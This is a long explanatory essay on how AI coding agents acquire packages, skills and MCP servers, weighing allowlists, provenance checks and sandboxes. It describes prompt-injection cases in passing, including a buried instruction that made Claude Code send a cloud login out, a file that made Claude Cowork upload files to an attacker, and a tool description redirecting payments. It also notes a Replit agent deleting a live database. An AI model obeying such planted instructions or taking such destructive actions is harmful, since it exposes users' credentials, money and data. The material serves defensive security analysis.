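Some programmers prefer tools that their agent writes for everyday work. *Pi* (Ronacher, 2026) describes a small coding agent of the same name. Real Python's *Pi* lists four tools that the agent has switched on by default: read, write, edit and a shell. A user who wants another feature asks Pi to build it, and Pi writes the code, reloads it and tests it until it works. Ronacher uses many skills but had the agent write them instead of downloading them. This gives much of the flexibility of an open world with less exposure to strangers' code.

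### OpenClaw and its marketplace

Pi is also the agent inside OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant that people run on their own machines and talk to through chat apps. OpenClaw spread quickly in early 2026. *ClawdPwned* reports that it had more than 141,000 stars (roughly, bookmarks) on GitHub and that people connected the agent to work chats, personal data and financial accounts.

Pi's design encourages users to make their own tools, but OpenClaw also has ClawHub, a public marketplace for skills and plugins. Anyone whose GitHub account is at least a week old can publish there, according to a July 2026 copy of the rules on OpenClaw Lab. Each release gets a permanent version record, so a publisher can't quietly alter a version that people have already installed.

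Qu, Xu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* that users install skills themselves, often without central review or IT oversight. An agent with shell access could run the same install command itself. OpenClaw lets an administrator restrict each agent to a list of named skills, but it applies no restriction by default. Its documentation advises users to treat third-party skills as untrusted code and read them before enabling them.

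ClawHub does check what people publish. OpenClaw's *Security Audits* describes automated scans that give each release a status, such as Pass, Review, Warn or Malicious, and a separate risk level for how much power it has. The scans mainly check whether a skill's contents match its description. A skill that publishes posts from the user's account may need a password, and the audit doesn't count this against the skill if the description makes the need clear. OpenClaw cautions that a Pass is no guarantee. The audits also cover only what publishers submit to ClawHub, so a user who installs a skill directly from a code repository does so without this check.

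Even with these checks, ClawHub is still open-world, because it blocks what its scanners or moderators flag as bad and admits everything else.

### Safeguards that work afterwards

Supporters of open acquisition mostly want to rely on reputation, logging, revocation and liability. These take less human time than reviewing every resource in advance, because people mainly deal with the resources that cause trouble.

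ClawHub shows a skill's owner, version history, downloads and stars as signs of reputation. These help in judging established publishers but are little use for new ones, so the hobbyist's parser would look much like a thief's first upload.

Logging lets a company find out which agents used a bad resource. OpenClaw records where an installed skill came from. *Registry-Governed Agent Lifecycle* (2026) proposes keeping each agent's evaluation history in a company's registry after the company retires the agent and removes it from search, so that auditors can see why the agent was approved.

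Revocation removes a resource from circulation. Under the rules that OpenClaw Lab copied, ClawHub hides a skill automatically once more than three users have reported it. According to OpenClaw's *Moderation and Account Safety*, moderators can also hide listings and ban publishers. Hiding a skill prevents new installations, but each installed copy is a folder on a user's machine and may stay there until somebody deletes it.

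Liability for damage would give an identifiable software company with assets reason to be careful, but a criminal with a week-old account is hard to find and sue. The law could hold the marketplace responsible instead, but the marketplace would then have good reason to inspect everything before listing it. That would bring back much of the cost and gatekeeping that open-world supporters object to.

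The strongest objection is that these safeguards come too late. Users can't report a malicious skill until someone notices it, and by then it may have stolen passwords that moderators can't recover. ClawHub's history supports this. According to Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, ClawHub added its scanners after researchers published findings of malicious campaigns in February 2026. Unit 42 then found five more malicious skills that the scanners had not blocked, which OpenClaw deleted after Unit 42 reported them.

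Defenders of open-world acquisition can reply that closed lists also do harm before anyone notices, for example by keeping a vulnerable package in use. They can also recommend waiting a few days before installing a new release, so that scanners and other users have time to find problems. But waiting also delays security fixes, and it works less well if everyone does it.

A better reply is that the possible damage may be small. The earlier calculation favoured refusing an unknown package if more than about one in 10,000 was harmful, but it assumed $1 million of possible damage. If the agent can reach only $1,000 worth of assets and a delay still costs $100, refusing makes sense only if more than one in 11 packages is harmful. In that case, letting the agent acquire resources freely and cleaning up quickly afterwards looks sensible. This argument is much weaker for the OpenClaw users who have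 connected their agents to their bank accounts.

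## The case for admitting resources by proof of origin

A middle option between approving every package beforehand and cleaning up afterwards is to let the agent use unlisted packages whose origin a program can verify. Security engineers call evidence of a resource's origin its provenance, which covers who made it, from what source and by what process.

The main advantage of proof of origin is that a machine can check it. Bloom Security, a company that sells protection in this area, counted the packages that AI agents install at dozens of organisations. *npm Trusted Publishing flaw left 1,500 packages open to attackers* (Adebayo, 2026) reports that a developer's machine can receive close to 350 a month, excluding dependencies. Vetting them at half an hour each would take 175 hours, roughly a working month for every developer, whereas an installer can verify a signature in a moment. The approach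 also suits unknown authors, who need nobody's approval and only have to publish in a way that leaves proof.

### From the author's code to the agent's machine

Suppose the hobbyist who wrote the parser publishes it with proof of origin. The source code is on GitHub, where each commit, or saved version of a project, has its own hash. As with a lockfile, the hash can be used to detect later changes to the code but not malware that was there from the start.

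A workflow, which is a script stored with the hobbyist's code, runs on GitHub's servers rather than on a laptop. It builds the package by turning the source into an installable file, then computes that file's hash. An attacker who can replace the file on a server can often replace the hash next to it, so the hash has to come from somebody the agent can identify.

A digital signature solves that problem. The signer uses a private key to sign the hash, and anyone with the matching public key can verify the signature. An attacker who controls the download server but lacks the private key can't produce a valid signature. Managing the keys used to be difficult, because authors had to guard them for years and users had to work out which key belonged to whom. When PyPI (2024) reviewed signatures that authors had uploaded under PGP, an older signing system, it found many that neither the registry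 nor its users could verify.

Sigstore, a free signing service, replaces the long-lived key with one that is useful only briefly. GitHub gives the running workflow an identity token, a signed message naming the repository and the workflow. The workflow creates a new key pair and sends the public key to Sigstore with the token. Sigstore checks the token and issues a short-lived certificate linking the key to the workflow's identity. The certificate includes the repository, the workflow file and the branch or tag of the code (Santos-Grueiro, 2026, *A Difference Without a Distinction*). The workflow signs with the private key and then discards it.

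The hobbyist's laptop holds no signing key for an attacker to steal, but anyone who can edit the workflow, or get their own code to run inside it, can obtain a certificate in the hobbyist's name.

The workflow signs an attestation. The usual format comes from in-toto, a framework for recording how people produce software. It has a subject, which gives the file's name and hash, and a predicate, which holds the claims about that file. *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* (2026) lists the claims for a build as the builder's identity, the instructions and parameters, the environment variables and the hashes of dependencies. An attestation stops an attacker from passing off a file built elsewhere as the output of the hobbyist's repository, but the attacker can still build malware in their own repository and get an equally valid attestation for it.

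Sigstore also records the signature in Rekor, a public transparency log to which new entries can be added but in which nobody can alter old ones unnoticed. The log is a tree of hashes in which each hash covers the two below it, so the top hash depends on every entry. Proving that an entry is in a log of *n* entries takes about log₂ *n* hashes, or about 30 for a log of a billion. The log doesn't block anything, but someone who signs in the hobbyist's name leaves a public record, which helps if anybody is monitoring the log.

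PyPI verifies attestations when authors upload them and rejects any that fail. The agent's side should check again before installing the package or running any of its code. The installer compares the download's hash with the one in the attestation, verifies the signature and certificate, confirms the log entry, and checks that the repository and builder are the ones it expected. Li and colleagues argue that text the agent reads can override a rule in its prompt, so the check belongs in the installer or proxy rather than in the model's instructions.

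These checks normally don't establish which registry supplied the file. Of the package systems that *Cryptographic Registry Provenance* (2026) reviews, only NuGet and Hex sign on the registry's behalf. If a company has an internal package called "report-tools" and a stranger publishes one with the same name on PyPI, an agent could fetch the stranger's package and find its attestation valid. Comparing the repository with the expected one would expose the mistake.

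### Whose signature counts

That comparison is hard to make for a package nobody has listed. A company knows which repository its own tools come from, but an agent that discovered the parser a minute ago knows only what the publisher wrote on the package's page.

A company chooses which identities to accept, and the agent may acquire a resource if it has a valid attestation signed by one of them. If the company accepts every identity, anyone with a free GitHub account qualifies, and the design is close to an open world with better records. If it accepts only fifty well-known organisations, it has an allowlist of publishers. Such a list is much shorter than a list of packages and covers each publisher's future releases, but it leaves out hobbyists.

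An installer can also judge a release by the package's own history. Since November 2025, pnpm, an alternative installer for npm packages, has had an optional setting that refuses any version with weaker evidence of origin than an earlier one. The setting is meant to block an attacker who steals a maintainer's password or upload token and publishes by hand, skipping the project's usual workflow.

Santos-Grueiro tested this rule on nearly 2,000 npm packages. It blocked the latest version of 1.6% of the most popular packages and 7.6% of recently updated ones. Most of these blocks occurred because maintainers had published a fix for an older version by hand. The rule is meant to improve security, but 14 of the 16 blocks among popular packages resulted from one such fix, which was a security patch.

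The rule also missed most attacks, because it can work only if an earlier release carried evidence, which was true of 17.5% of the attacked packages in Santos-Grueiro's census of npm malware. In a set of reconstructed incidents, pnpm flagged 17 malicious releases, but the attackers behind 15 of them had enough access to add evidence and avoid being flagged. A strict one-day wait before installing new releases would have kept out 36 of the 41 malicious releases in the set, without any cryptography. Those attackers weren't trying to outlast a waiting period, though, and some could probably have done so.

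Requiring exactly the same signer for every release would be stricter, but it produces too many alarms. It raised an alert for 75.8% of packages with at least two Sigstore-style signed releases, largely because the certificate includes the branch or tag, which often changes with each release. A usable rule would have to ignore the branch or tag and compare repositories.

### SLSA levels and the TanStack attack

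An attestation is only as reliable as the machine that produced it. The SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) framework grades build systems on this reliability. Build Level 1 requires only that provenance exists, so the provenance may be easy to forge. Level 2 requires a hosted build service and authenticated provenance. Level 3 adds isolation, so builds can't influence one another or reach the signing secrets.

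npm's built-in provenance reaches Level 2, according to SLSA (2026). This is enough to expose an impostor package, because an outsider can't produce provenance from a repository they don't control. It isn't enough if the outsider gets into the build itself.

On 11 May 2026, attackers published malicious versions of TanStack, a family of popular JavaScript packages, from inside the project's own release workflow. They first proposed a change to the project's code, and a badly configured workflow ran the proposed code with the project's own access. That code planted malicious files in a cache, a store of downloads that builds share to save time. When the release workflow later loaded the cache, it ran the attackers' code, which took the identity token from memory and published 84 malicious package files to npm across 42 TanStack packages. The malware spread to more than 170 packages in all.

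The attestations on these files were valid and listed the correct repository, workflow and branch. An agent that ran every check described above would have installed the malware. Unit 42 calls these the first malicious npm packages with valid SLSA provenance.

Kurmi (2026), whose company StepSecurity detected the attack, described the attestations as Level 3. The SLSA project disputes this because Level 3 requires a build system to prevent one build from contaminating another's cache and to keep the signing identity out of the build's reach. If SLSA is right, the attack is an argument for requiring a higher level, not against provenance in general. But Level 3 would not have corrected the bad configuration that let the attackers in. It also moves trust to someone else, because projects on GitHub currently reach Level 3 by using a shared workflow, and everyone who relies on the result has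 to trust whoever controls it.

SLSA estimates that a much simpler check, an alert for releases from failed workflow runs, would have revealed the attack within minutes. Both runs that published the malicious packages failed because a test caught a problem, but the packages were already out by then. Standard tools for verifying provenance don't check whether a run failed.

### Valid proof for a malicious change

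No level of build security helps if the source code is already malicious. In September 2026, an attacker published a malicious release of an MCP server package called dforge-mcp. Mascellino (2026) reports in *Attackers Abuse npm Trusted Publishing in GHAPPIER Campaign* that the attacker could already change the project's main code, perhaps through a developer's infected computer. The attacker edited the release workflow to publish without human involvement, and GitHub then built and signed the malware as usual.

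The release was the newest version for about 35 minutes. It contained a program that gave the attacker remote control of any machine on which somebody started the MCP server. The security company CloudSEK investigated and found that the attacker had exploited no flaw in GitHub, npm or any package. It concluded, "Provenance attests where an artefact was built, not whether its source was honest."

The main limit of admitting resources by proof of origin is that a valid signature shows who built a file and how, but not whether the file is harmless, broken or malicious.

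SLSA's newer Source Track addresses part of the problem by recording how each change entered the code, including whether anyone reviewed it. An installer could then refuse a release that a second person had not approved. This would make an attack like the one on dforge-mcp harder, but a hobbyist who works alone has nobody to give that approval.

Some registries also offer staged publishing, in which a release waits until a maintainer approves it with a second proof of identity. This could well have held up both the TanStack and dforge-mcp releases, if the attackers couldn't approve them themselves. It brings back a human step, but the maintainer does it once per release, so each company that uses the package doesn't have to.

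Independent rebuilding catches a different kind of tampering. Someone else builds the same source code on separate machines and compares the result with the published file. A contaminated build such as TanStack's should produce a mismatch, while malware in the source would appear in both copies. *Reproducibility is Not Enough* (Solarin, Kalu and colleagues, 2026) tried this on 34,005 packages from four registries. Depending on the registry, between 53% and 87% of completed rebuilds matched the published file, apart from harmless differences such as timestamps and documentation.

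Most of the mismatches had innocent causes, such as unrecorded versions of build tools. A failed match is therefore weak evidence of an attack, and an agent that refused every mismatched package would reject many good ones. The most common obstacle was finding out which commit a package came from, which a good attestation records.

### How many resources carry proof

npm introduced attestations in 2023 and PyPI in 2024, and most packages still have none. Solarin and colleagues found them on the latest release of between 2.0% and 6.6% of packages, depending on the registry. Santos-Grueiro's figures look far higher, with provenance on at least one release of 43% of sampled npm packages and 40% of those from PyPI. The samples explain much of the gap, because Santos-Grueiro studied packages that publish often, and frequent publishers tend to automate their releases.

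Adoption is highest among the packages that agents are most likely to need. PyPI (2025) reported that more than 50,000 projects used trusted publishing, in which a registered workflow uploads releases using a short-lived identity instead of a stored password. These uploads made up over 20% of the year's files. According to Sigstore, such projects produce attestations by default if they use the standard GitHub tool for uploading, so their maintainers don't have to learn any cryptography.

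Trusted and staged publishing on npm were still optional and unevenly adopted in August 2026, according to InfoQ (2026). Many programmers have asked for packages signed by their authors, but npm has declined for a decade because it expects the extra work to deter contributors.

Because few packages have attestations, an agent that required them would refuse well over 90% of packages, nearly all of them harmless. The benefit depends on how often attackers have attestations too. If *a* is the share of harmful packages with valid attestations and *b* is the share of harmless ones, learning that a package has a valid attestation multiplies the odds that it is harmful by *a*/*b*. With invented values of 1% for *a* and 5% for *b*, odds of 1 to 1,000 fall to 1 to 5,000. That would still be too risky in the earlier example with $1 million at stake, where the threshold was about one in 10,000. If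 attackers obtained attestations as readily as honest authors, *a*/*b* would be 1 and the check would leave the odds unchanged.

Many attackers don't currently bother to obtain provenance attestations. Endor Labs traced one npm campaign through 1,136 malicious versions of 384 packages and found that, after the first wave, it typically spread through stolen upload tokens and without provenance. A rule that required attestations would have blocked those releases. If many installers enforced the rule, attackers would have more reason to obtain attestations. TanStack and dforge-mcp show two ways to obtain them.

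Coverage is patchier for the other resources agents acquire. In April 2025, the Open Source Security Foundation released version 1.0 of a model-signing tool that signs the hashes of all the files in a model. The signature can show that the weights are the ones the publisher released, but not what data they were trained on, and retraining a large model to compare the results is expensive.

An MCP server distributed as an npm or PyPI package can carry that package's attestation, as dforge-mcp did. When a server runs on the provider's own machines, the agent has no file to hash, so a signature on the published code doesn't establish that the provider is running that code.

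Skills and plugins (bundles that may combine skills, scripts and MCP servers) have the least proof of origin. Li and colleagues report that skills install without signatures or a list of the permissions they need. Red Hat (2026) describes coding-agent plugins whose updates have no pinned version or hash, so reinstalling one fetches whatever is in the repository at that moment. *Malicious Skill Files and the Agent Plugins Supply Chain* (2026) describes Agent Plugins 1.0, a common plugin format that OpenAI, Microsoft, AWS and two other companies published in August 2026. A shared format should at least make it easier to attach signatures that every agent can check.

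### Two checks that failed

A sound method gives no protection if the software skips a step. Some plugin marketplaces review a plugin once and pin it to the hash of the reviewed commit. In September 2026, the security company AIR disclosed that four major coding agents (Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Gemini CLI) requested the pinned commit but never verified that they had received it. AIR's *Plugin4Shell*, named after the flaw, explains that anyone who controlled a plugin's repository could make the agent install different code while the plugin still appeared to be pinned to the reviewed commit.

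Trent (2026) notes in *When Your AI Coding Agent Becomes the Attack Vector* that Claude Code and Codex also update plugins automatically by default, so an attacker could replace a harmless plugin without the user doing anything. AIR sells its own marketplace and has an interest in the subject, but vendors' responses support the finding. Anthropic and OpenAI fixed their agents. Microsoft had not fixed Copilot when Constantin (2026) reported on the flaw four days later in *Plugin4Shell*, and Google declined to fix Gemini CLI because it was retiring the product.

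The fix amounts to one line of code that compares the installed commit with the pin and stops if they differ. The hashes worked as intended. The missing comparison was inside the agent, so a marketplace couldn't fully solve the problem for its users, and a company also has to trust the agent's own software.

The second failure concerned how npm identified repositories. A maintainer who sets up trusted publishing on npm registers the repository that may publish the package. Until the first release from that repository, npm identified it by name and ignored the permanent number that GitHub assigns. If the maintainer later renamed or deleted the repository, a stranger could sometimes claim the old name and, with it, the right to publish. Zorz (2026) reports in *npm Trusted Publishing flaw exposed 1,500+ npm packages to takeover* that Bloom Security found more than 1,500 packages exposed in this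 way.

A malicious release published like this would also have a valid attestation. The repository name in it would exactly match the one the maintainer had registered, so a name check would pass. The packages averaged only several hundred downloads a month, and nobody knows whether an attacker used the flaw, but Bloom says it blocked a customer's agent from installing one of them.

Bloom reported the problem in June 2026, and GitHub, which owns npm, announced a fix on 2 October. A new registration now expires unless the project publishes through it within 48 hours, and the first release ties the registration to the repository's permanent identity, according to The Hacker News' *GitHub Tightens npm Publishing After Flaw Left 1,500+ Packages Vulnerable to Hijacking* (2026). GitHub's statement did not make clear whether older registrations already in use had also been tied to a permanent identity.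 Skills have a similar weakness, and AIR reports that takeovers of the repositories behind 925 skills affected 134,000 agents.

### Tracing and recall

Defenders of provenance can still argue that it is worth having because it shortens the investigation after an attack. Martin-Jones cites the December 2024 attack on Ultralytics, a popular computer-vision package, in *Introducing PyPI digital attestation support*. The project used trusted publishing and attestations, so responders could audit the attackers' actions while the incident was under way and afterwards.

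The dforge-mcp case supports the same point. The malicious release's attestation is still in Sigstore's log and identifies the attacker's commit. If the attacker had uploaded a file by hand with a stolen token, investigators would have had the file and an account name but no record of the build. Once investigators know a workflow is compromised, they can also search for its other signed releases from the same period, including ones nobody has reported yet.

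Hashes also help with recalling a bad release. A company that keeps its agents' lockfiles can search them to find which projects installed it, and CloudSEK recommends treating any lockfile that pins the malicious dforge-mcp release as a warning sign. This works better for packages than for skills, which often leave no comparable record.

Recall still depends on someone announcing the problem. When CloudSEK published its report on 20 September, eleven days after the malicious release, neither the maintainer nor the two main public databases of vulnerable packages had issued a warning, so an agent that checked those databases daily would have missed the problem.

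## The case for free acquisition inside a sandbox

Supporters of sandboxing expect some bad resources to get past allowlists and signature checks, so they would rather limit what a resource can do once the agent is running it. The agent could then install the hobbyist's parser without a review or a signature, since a malicious version could do little harm inside the sandbox. A sandbox also works the same way whether or not anyone knows that a package is bad, which matters in cases like dforge-mcp, where public warnings were slow to appear. In the earlier calculation, a sandbox lowers *H*, the damage a harmful package can do, which makes refusing unknown packages harder to justify.

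### Lampson's confinement problem

The idea of confining a program is much older than AI agents. In *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, Lampson (1973) asked how a customer can run someone else's program on private data without the program passing that data to the program's owner. Lampson assumed that the computer could already stop the program from opening files without permission. The remaining problem was that the program could leak the data it needed for its job.

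Such a program can hurt the customer by doing the job badly or by leaking their data. The customer can check the results for errors, as the company with the old reports could by comparing the parser's tables with the originals. But a leak usually leaves no sign, because copying a report doesn't change it.

Lampson listed ways the program might leak data. It could keep the data until its owner next calls it, write the data to a file the owner can read, or send a message. More subtly, it could encode the data in the bill it sends the customer, or vary its load on the machine in a pattern that another program can read. Lampson sorted these into storage channels, legitimate channels (such as the bill) and covert channels, which nobody designed to carry information.

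Forbidding a program to call any other program would confine it, but Lampson thought this impractical because even ordinary requests to the operating system count as calls. His weaker rule lets a confined program call trusted programs and requires the system to confine any other program it calls. An agent's sandbox therefore has to cover the shell, the parser and whatever the parser starts.

Lampson proposed letting the customer decide what goes into the legitimate and covert channels or, with less effort, limiting how much data the covert ones can carry. According to lecture slides from Purdue University, Steven Lipner concluded in a 1975 reply that designers could close the storage and legitimate channels with little loss of speed, but that closing the covert ones would slow the system unreasonably. Today's agent sandboxes mostly follow this division and concentrate on files and network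 connections.

### The layers and what they assume

File permissions control which files the agent's programs can read or change. NVIDIA's *Customize Sandbox Policies* describes how this works in OpenShell, the company's system for running agents. An administrator lists some folders as read-only and others as writable, and the agent can't open anything else. Changing these rules means destroying the sandbox and making a new one.

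This assumes that the permitted folders hold no secrets, although project folders often contain passwords. It also assumes that people check the agent's changes. Some project files run automatically when a programmer saves a version or builds the software, so Docker's *Isolation layers* advises users to treat the agent's changes like those of an untrusted contributor.

System-call filters work at a lower level. A program makes a system call when it asks the kernel, the core of the operating system, to open a file or start another program. The filter blocks dangerous calls from every program the agent starts. NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* argues that checks inside the agent's own software can't do this, because that software loses control of a program after starting it. *Sandlock* (Wang and Zheng, 2026) describes a sandbox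 that enforces file, network and system-call rules without administrator rights and adds only about 5 milliseconds to a program's startup time. Filtering still depends on the kernel handling the allowed calls safely.

A container gives programs their own view of the files, processes and network, so they can't see the rest of the machine. The programs still share the machine's kernel, and Anthropic warns in its deployment guide that a kernel flaw could let code escape the container. A system called gVisor reduces this risk by handling most system calls in a substitute kernel, which exposes less of the real one.

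A micro virtual machine, or microVM, has its own kernel, so a flaw in that kernel doesn't directly expose the host, the computer on which the microVM runs. Anthropic's guide reports that one kind, Firecracker, can start in under 125 milliseconds with less than 5 mebibytes of extra memory. Docker gives the agent administrator rights inside its microVMs, which suits open acquisition because many installers need them. Rather than limit those rights, Docker relies on the hypervisor, the software that separates the virtual machine from the host. Isolation therefore depends on a sound hypervisor and a sound choice of what the host shares with the sandbox.

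In *Tracekit Box* (Ghosh, 2026), the agent's microVM has no network card, only a few fixed connections to the host, where an egress proxy decides whether to allow each request. The host also looks up internet addresses, so the agent can't hide data in those lookups.

A proxy works only if no traffic goes around it. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) makes the broader point that a sandbox is effective only if it covers every relevant effect. Acquired tools are easily left uncovered. When a user registers a local MCP server through Docker's gateway, for example, the server runs on the host, not in the microVM, so the sandbox does little to contain it.

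According to InfoQ (2025), Anthropic stresses that a sandbox must limit both file and network access. Without network limits, a hijacked agent could send out the files it can read, and without file limits, it could escape the sandbox and reach the network.

The last layer keeps credentials outside the sandbox, as Anthropic's cloud sessions do for GitHub. Docker's *Manage credentials* describes a system that gives the agent a placeholder, which a proxy on the host replaces with the real key in requests to domains approved for that key. A malicious package that copies the placeholder can't use it elsewhere. Ghosh's version inserts each key into only one field of the request, and only if the address matches exactly. Services sometimes repeat a key in their replies, so both systems try to mask it there, though Docker doesn't guarantee that this works.

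Credential injection prevents theft of the key but not its misuse. Under the definition of effective authority given earlier, the agent still has every power that the key gives it through the proxy. Credential injection therefore depends on somebody having issued a key with narrow permissions.

Because agents have escaped from both containers and virtual machines, *Airlock* (Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues, 2026) proposes a stronger separation. It puts the rules, credentials and logs in a second virtual machine, which the processor's hardware isolates from the agent's machine and from the host. The rules should then hold even if the agent takes over its own machine's kernel. In the prototype, file performance and the delay on small messages worsened by less than 15%, but network capacity fell by half or more. The design assumes that the hardware, its built-in software and everything in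 the second machine are sound.

None of this helps people who don't use a sandbox. *SideKernel* (2026) reports, on anecdotal evidence, that this is most users of coding agents.

### Private data, untrusted content and outside communication

Designers also need to know which permissions are dangerous together. *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) gives a widely used rule that an agent is at risk of data theft if it has access to private data, reads untrusted content and can communicate externally.

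Willison's reason is that language models can't reliably distinguish their user's instructions from instructions in the material they read. If an attacker can get text in front of the agent, the agent may fetch the private data and send it out. Removing any one of the three prevents this. Willison distrusts filters advertised as catching 95% of attacks, since an attacker can keep trying until one gets through.

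Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* (May 2026) describes an exercise that supports relying on boundaries. A researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude Code a prompt with a buried instruction to send the employee's cloud login to an outside address. Claude did so in 24 of 25 runs. Because the prompt came from the employee, the model's defences had nothing suspicious to detect. Anthropic concluded that only limits on file access or outbound network traffic would have stopped the theft.

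The rule concerns theft alone. An agent that can write to a company's only copy of its records can ruin them without contacting anyone.

### Open installation with closed egress

A sandbox with open egress lets the agent fetch anything at any time, but it also lets a malicious package send data anywhere. Open installation with closed egress separates installing packages from handling private data. While the agent installs packages, it has untrusted content and a network connection but no private data. The system then closes the network before copying the private data in, so the sandbox never has all three of Willison's ingredients at once.

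The order matters because some packages run code during installation. OpenAI says Codex's cloud version gives setup scripts access to the user's secrets and removes those secrets before the agent starts. This keeps them from the agent, but setup also has network access, so a malicious package installed then could steal them.

The sandbox must also never go back online with the same contents. Lampson required a confined program to have no memory between calls, because otherwise it could save data and leak it later. A parser could do the same if the company restored network access after the job. NVIDIA recommends creating a new sandbox for each task or replacing the sandbox regularly, partly so that secrets don't build up inside.

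A need that appears mid-task is harder to handle. The agent learns that it lacks a parser only after it has opened a confidential report, when the network is already closed. The company could start a fresh sandbox, install the parser there, close the network and copy the reports in again. This takes longer than installing the parser in the original sandbox, but much less time than reviewing the parser's code.

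The agent's package requests still send a little information out of the sandbox. If a registry holds a million packages, choosing one reveals at most about 20 bits, since log₂ 1,000,000 ≈ 20. Ten choices could reveal 200 bits, or 25 characters of ordinary text. That is far too little to leak a customer database but enough to leak a password, which is another reason to keep passwords out of the sandbox. Limiting a channel's capacity in this way is Lampson's less demanding remedy, and it works only if the agent can send nothing except package names.

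### AgentBound's permission manifests

Somebody still has to decide what each program in the sandbox may reach, and doing this by hand for every new tool would bring back much of the reviewing work. *AgentBound* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2026; first released in 2025) automates part of this decision for MCP servers. It is modeled on Android, where an app declares the permissions it needs, such as camera access, and the phone blocks the rest.

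An AgentBound manifest is a short file listing the permissions a server needs, drawn from a fixed vocabulary that includes reading files, writing files, running commands and connecting to the network. GPT-5 mini reads the server's code and documentation and writes five draft manifests, giving a reason for each permission. GPT-5, a stronger model, compares the drafts with the code and merges them. The software rejects any permission outside the vocabulary. Bühler and colleagues ran this process on 296 of the most popular servers for $99.25, which included a second run with Android's own permissions for comparison.

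The manifest gives only general permissions. When the server starts, the user chooses the specific folders and web addresses, and AgentBound runs the server in a Docker container that blocks everything else. According to the manifests, 83.1% of the servers need to make outgoing connections and 74.1% need to read files, so at least 57% need both. The user's choices are especially important for those servers, because the manifest alone would let them both access private data and communicate with the outside.

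The headline accuracy of 80.9% is based on only 21 responses. Bühler and colleagues sent manifests to the developers of 96 servers, and 74% never replied. Seventeen accepted the manifest and four rejected it; the figure excludes four who were still discussing it. One developer pointed out that the manifest allowed file reading that the server didn't need.

Two of the researchers also wrote manifests by hand for 48 servers, which took each of them eight hours. The automatic versions agreed on 787 of 816 entries, or 96.4%. Easy cases inflate that percentage, because most servers plainly don't need most permissions, such as Bluetooth. Only 28 of the 48 manifests matched completely. In 23 of the 29 disagreements, the automatic version left out a permission that the person had included, which may break a feature but doesn't expose anything.

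The researchers then tested what AgentBound blocks. Their own malicious server stole a login key when it ran without limits. With the network closed, it read the key but couldn't send it, and with file access also limited, it couldn't read the key. They also tested 14 malicious or vulnerable servers from public collections. AgentBound stopped the attacks on eight and some of those on a ninth. For example, a maps server that secretly switched to an attacker's address could no longer connect.

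The attacks on the other five stayed within the permissions or didn't involve files or the network. In one, the description of a harmless-looking clock tool contained instructions for the agent to redirect cryptocurrency payments made with a different tool. The payment tool was allowed to make payments, so AgentBound didn't block the attack.

These tests don't show what the system would do with a server that was malicious from the start, because the researchers wrote some of the manifests by hand and generated the others from harmless versions of the servers. If the model generated a manifest from code that stole files, it might well list file access as something the server needs. The user would then have to notice that a server that tells the time, for example, doesn't need to read documents.

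AgentBound also installs each server's package before it closes the network. Docker normally attaches shared folders when a container starts, so malicious installation code would probably have access to both the folders and the network. Installing the package first in a container without shared folders would fix this.

AgentBound adds little delay. It added an average of 0.6 milliseconds to each operation on a Mac and 0.29 milliseconds on a Linux machine. Servers took about 0.1 to 0.4 seconds longer to start, which is short compared with the time a language model takes to answer.

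### Network rules for each program

AgentBound gives each MCP server its own container, but a coding agent may run dozens of programs in one sandbox. If those programs share a list of approved domains, an unknown parser can reach every site that an installer can.

OpenShell avoids this by pairing destinations with programs. Each rule lists some web addresses and the programs that may contact them, and the proxy allows a connection only if the address and the program appear in the same rule. In an example from NVIDIA, the Python installer pip can reach PyPI, while Claude Code and GitHub's command-line tool can reach GitHub. Pip can't reach GitHub, and Claude Code can't reach PyPI directly. A parser that isn't in any rule can't connect to any address, even while pip is online.

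Administrators can narrow a rule to particular methods and pages on a site. They can also change network rules while the sandbox is running, so an agent that needs a new site doesn't have to start again.

Network rules for individual programs work best when each program has one purpose. A rule that lets the Python interpreter reach a site covers every script that runs in it, including one the agent has just downloaded. The agent also still chooses how to use an approved program, so a rule that lets GitHub's tool reach GitHub does not control what the agent posts there.

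### Work that needs real accounts

Critics object that a tight sandbox makes an agent safe by making it less useful. An agent can convert old reports in a sandbox because it needs only copies of the files, but an agent that books travel or repairs a live database has to change something outside. Bühler and colleagues cite an incident in which a coding agent from Replit deleted a live database. A sandbox around the agent's programs would not have prevented that if its job required the database connection.

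Anthropic's experience supports the objection. Code that Claude runs in the claude.ai chat service can do very little damage, but it has no access to the user's files and no lasting workspace. Claude Code works on the user's machine because coding agents are much less useful without that access.

Supporters reply that agents often need less access than they get. An agent can work on a copy of a project and hand back its changes, which Ghosh's system approves or rejects file by file. It can also have read-only access to a database, and Anthropic notes that companies can use such agents much more widely. For actions that must happen in the real world, the service itself has to impose limits, such as a low spending limit on a payment card. This reply is reasonable, but it means that the sandbox isn't enough on its own.

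### Data in permitted channels

Another objection is that a permitted connection can carry data out, as PromptArmor's examples with npm and GitHub showed. Ghosh says that Tracekit Box controls where an agent can connect but doesn't check what it sends. Sandboxes also rarely block all outbound traffic, since most agents have to contact a language model on someone else's servers.

That necessary connection allowed a leak in Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work. An outside researcher showed that a malicious file could make Claude upload the user's other files to an attacker's Anthropic account. The proxy let the upload through because it went to Anthropic's own address, which Cowork must be able to reach. Anthropic now treats approving a domain as granting access to every function available there, including file uploads. Its proxy now accepts only requests that carry the sandbox's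 own token, so a request with an attacker's key fails.

The fix resembles Lampson's treatment of the bill, in which the customer, not the program, determines what goes into a legitimate channel. But Anthropic had to know its own service in detail to make the fix, and a company would have to repeat that work for every site its agents use.

Keeping the list short makes this more practical. In INNOQ's *I sandboxed my coding agents. Now I control their network*, a developer at the consultancy describes running agents in a virtual machine with 12 approved addresses and no web search. The agents don't ask permission for each step. The developer uses a separate chatbot with almost no private data to search the web for current information. The list still includes two kinds of package registry, and the developer accepts the remaining risk of a malicious package.

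## How much capability a closed world costs

How much unforeseen needs limit a closed-world agent depends on how often its list omits a resource it needs. Suppose a task needs *n* resources, the list covers each with probability *p*, and the gaps are independent. The agent can finish a fraction *p*ⁿ of its tasks. With five resources, that is about 77% if *p* is 0.95 and 95% if *p* is 0.99. With 20 resources, the figures drop to about 36% and 82%.

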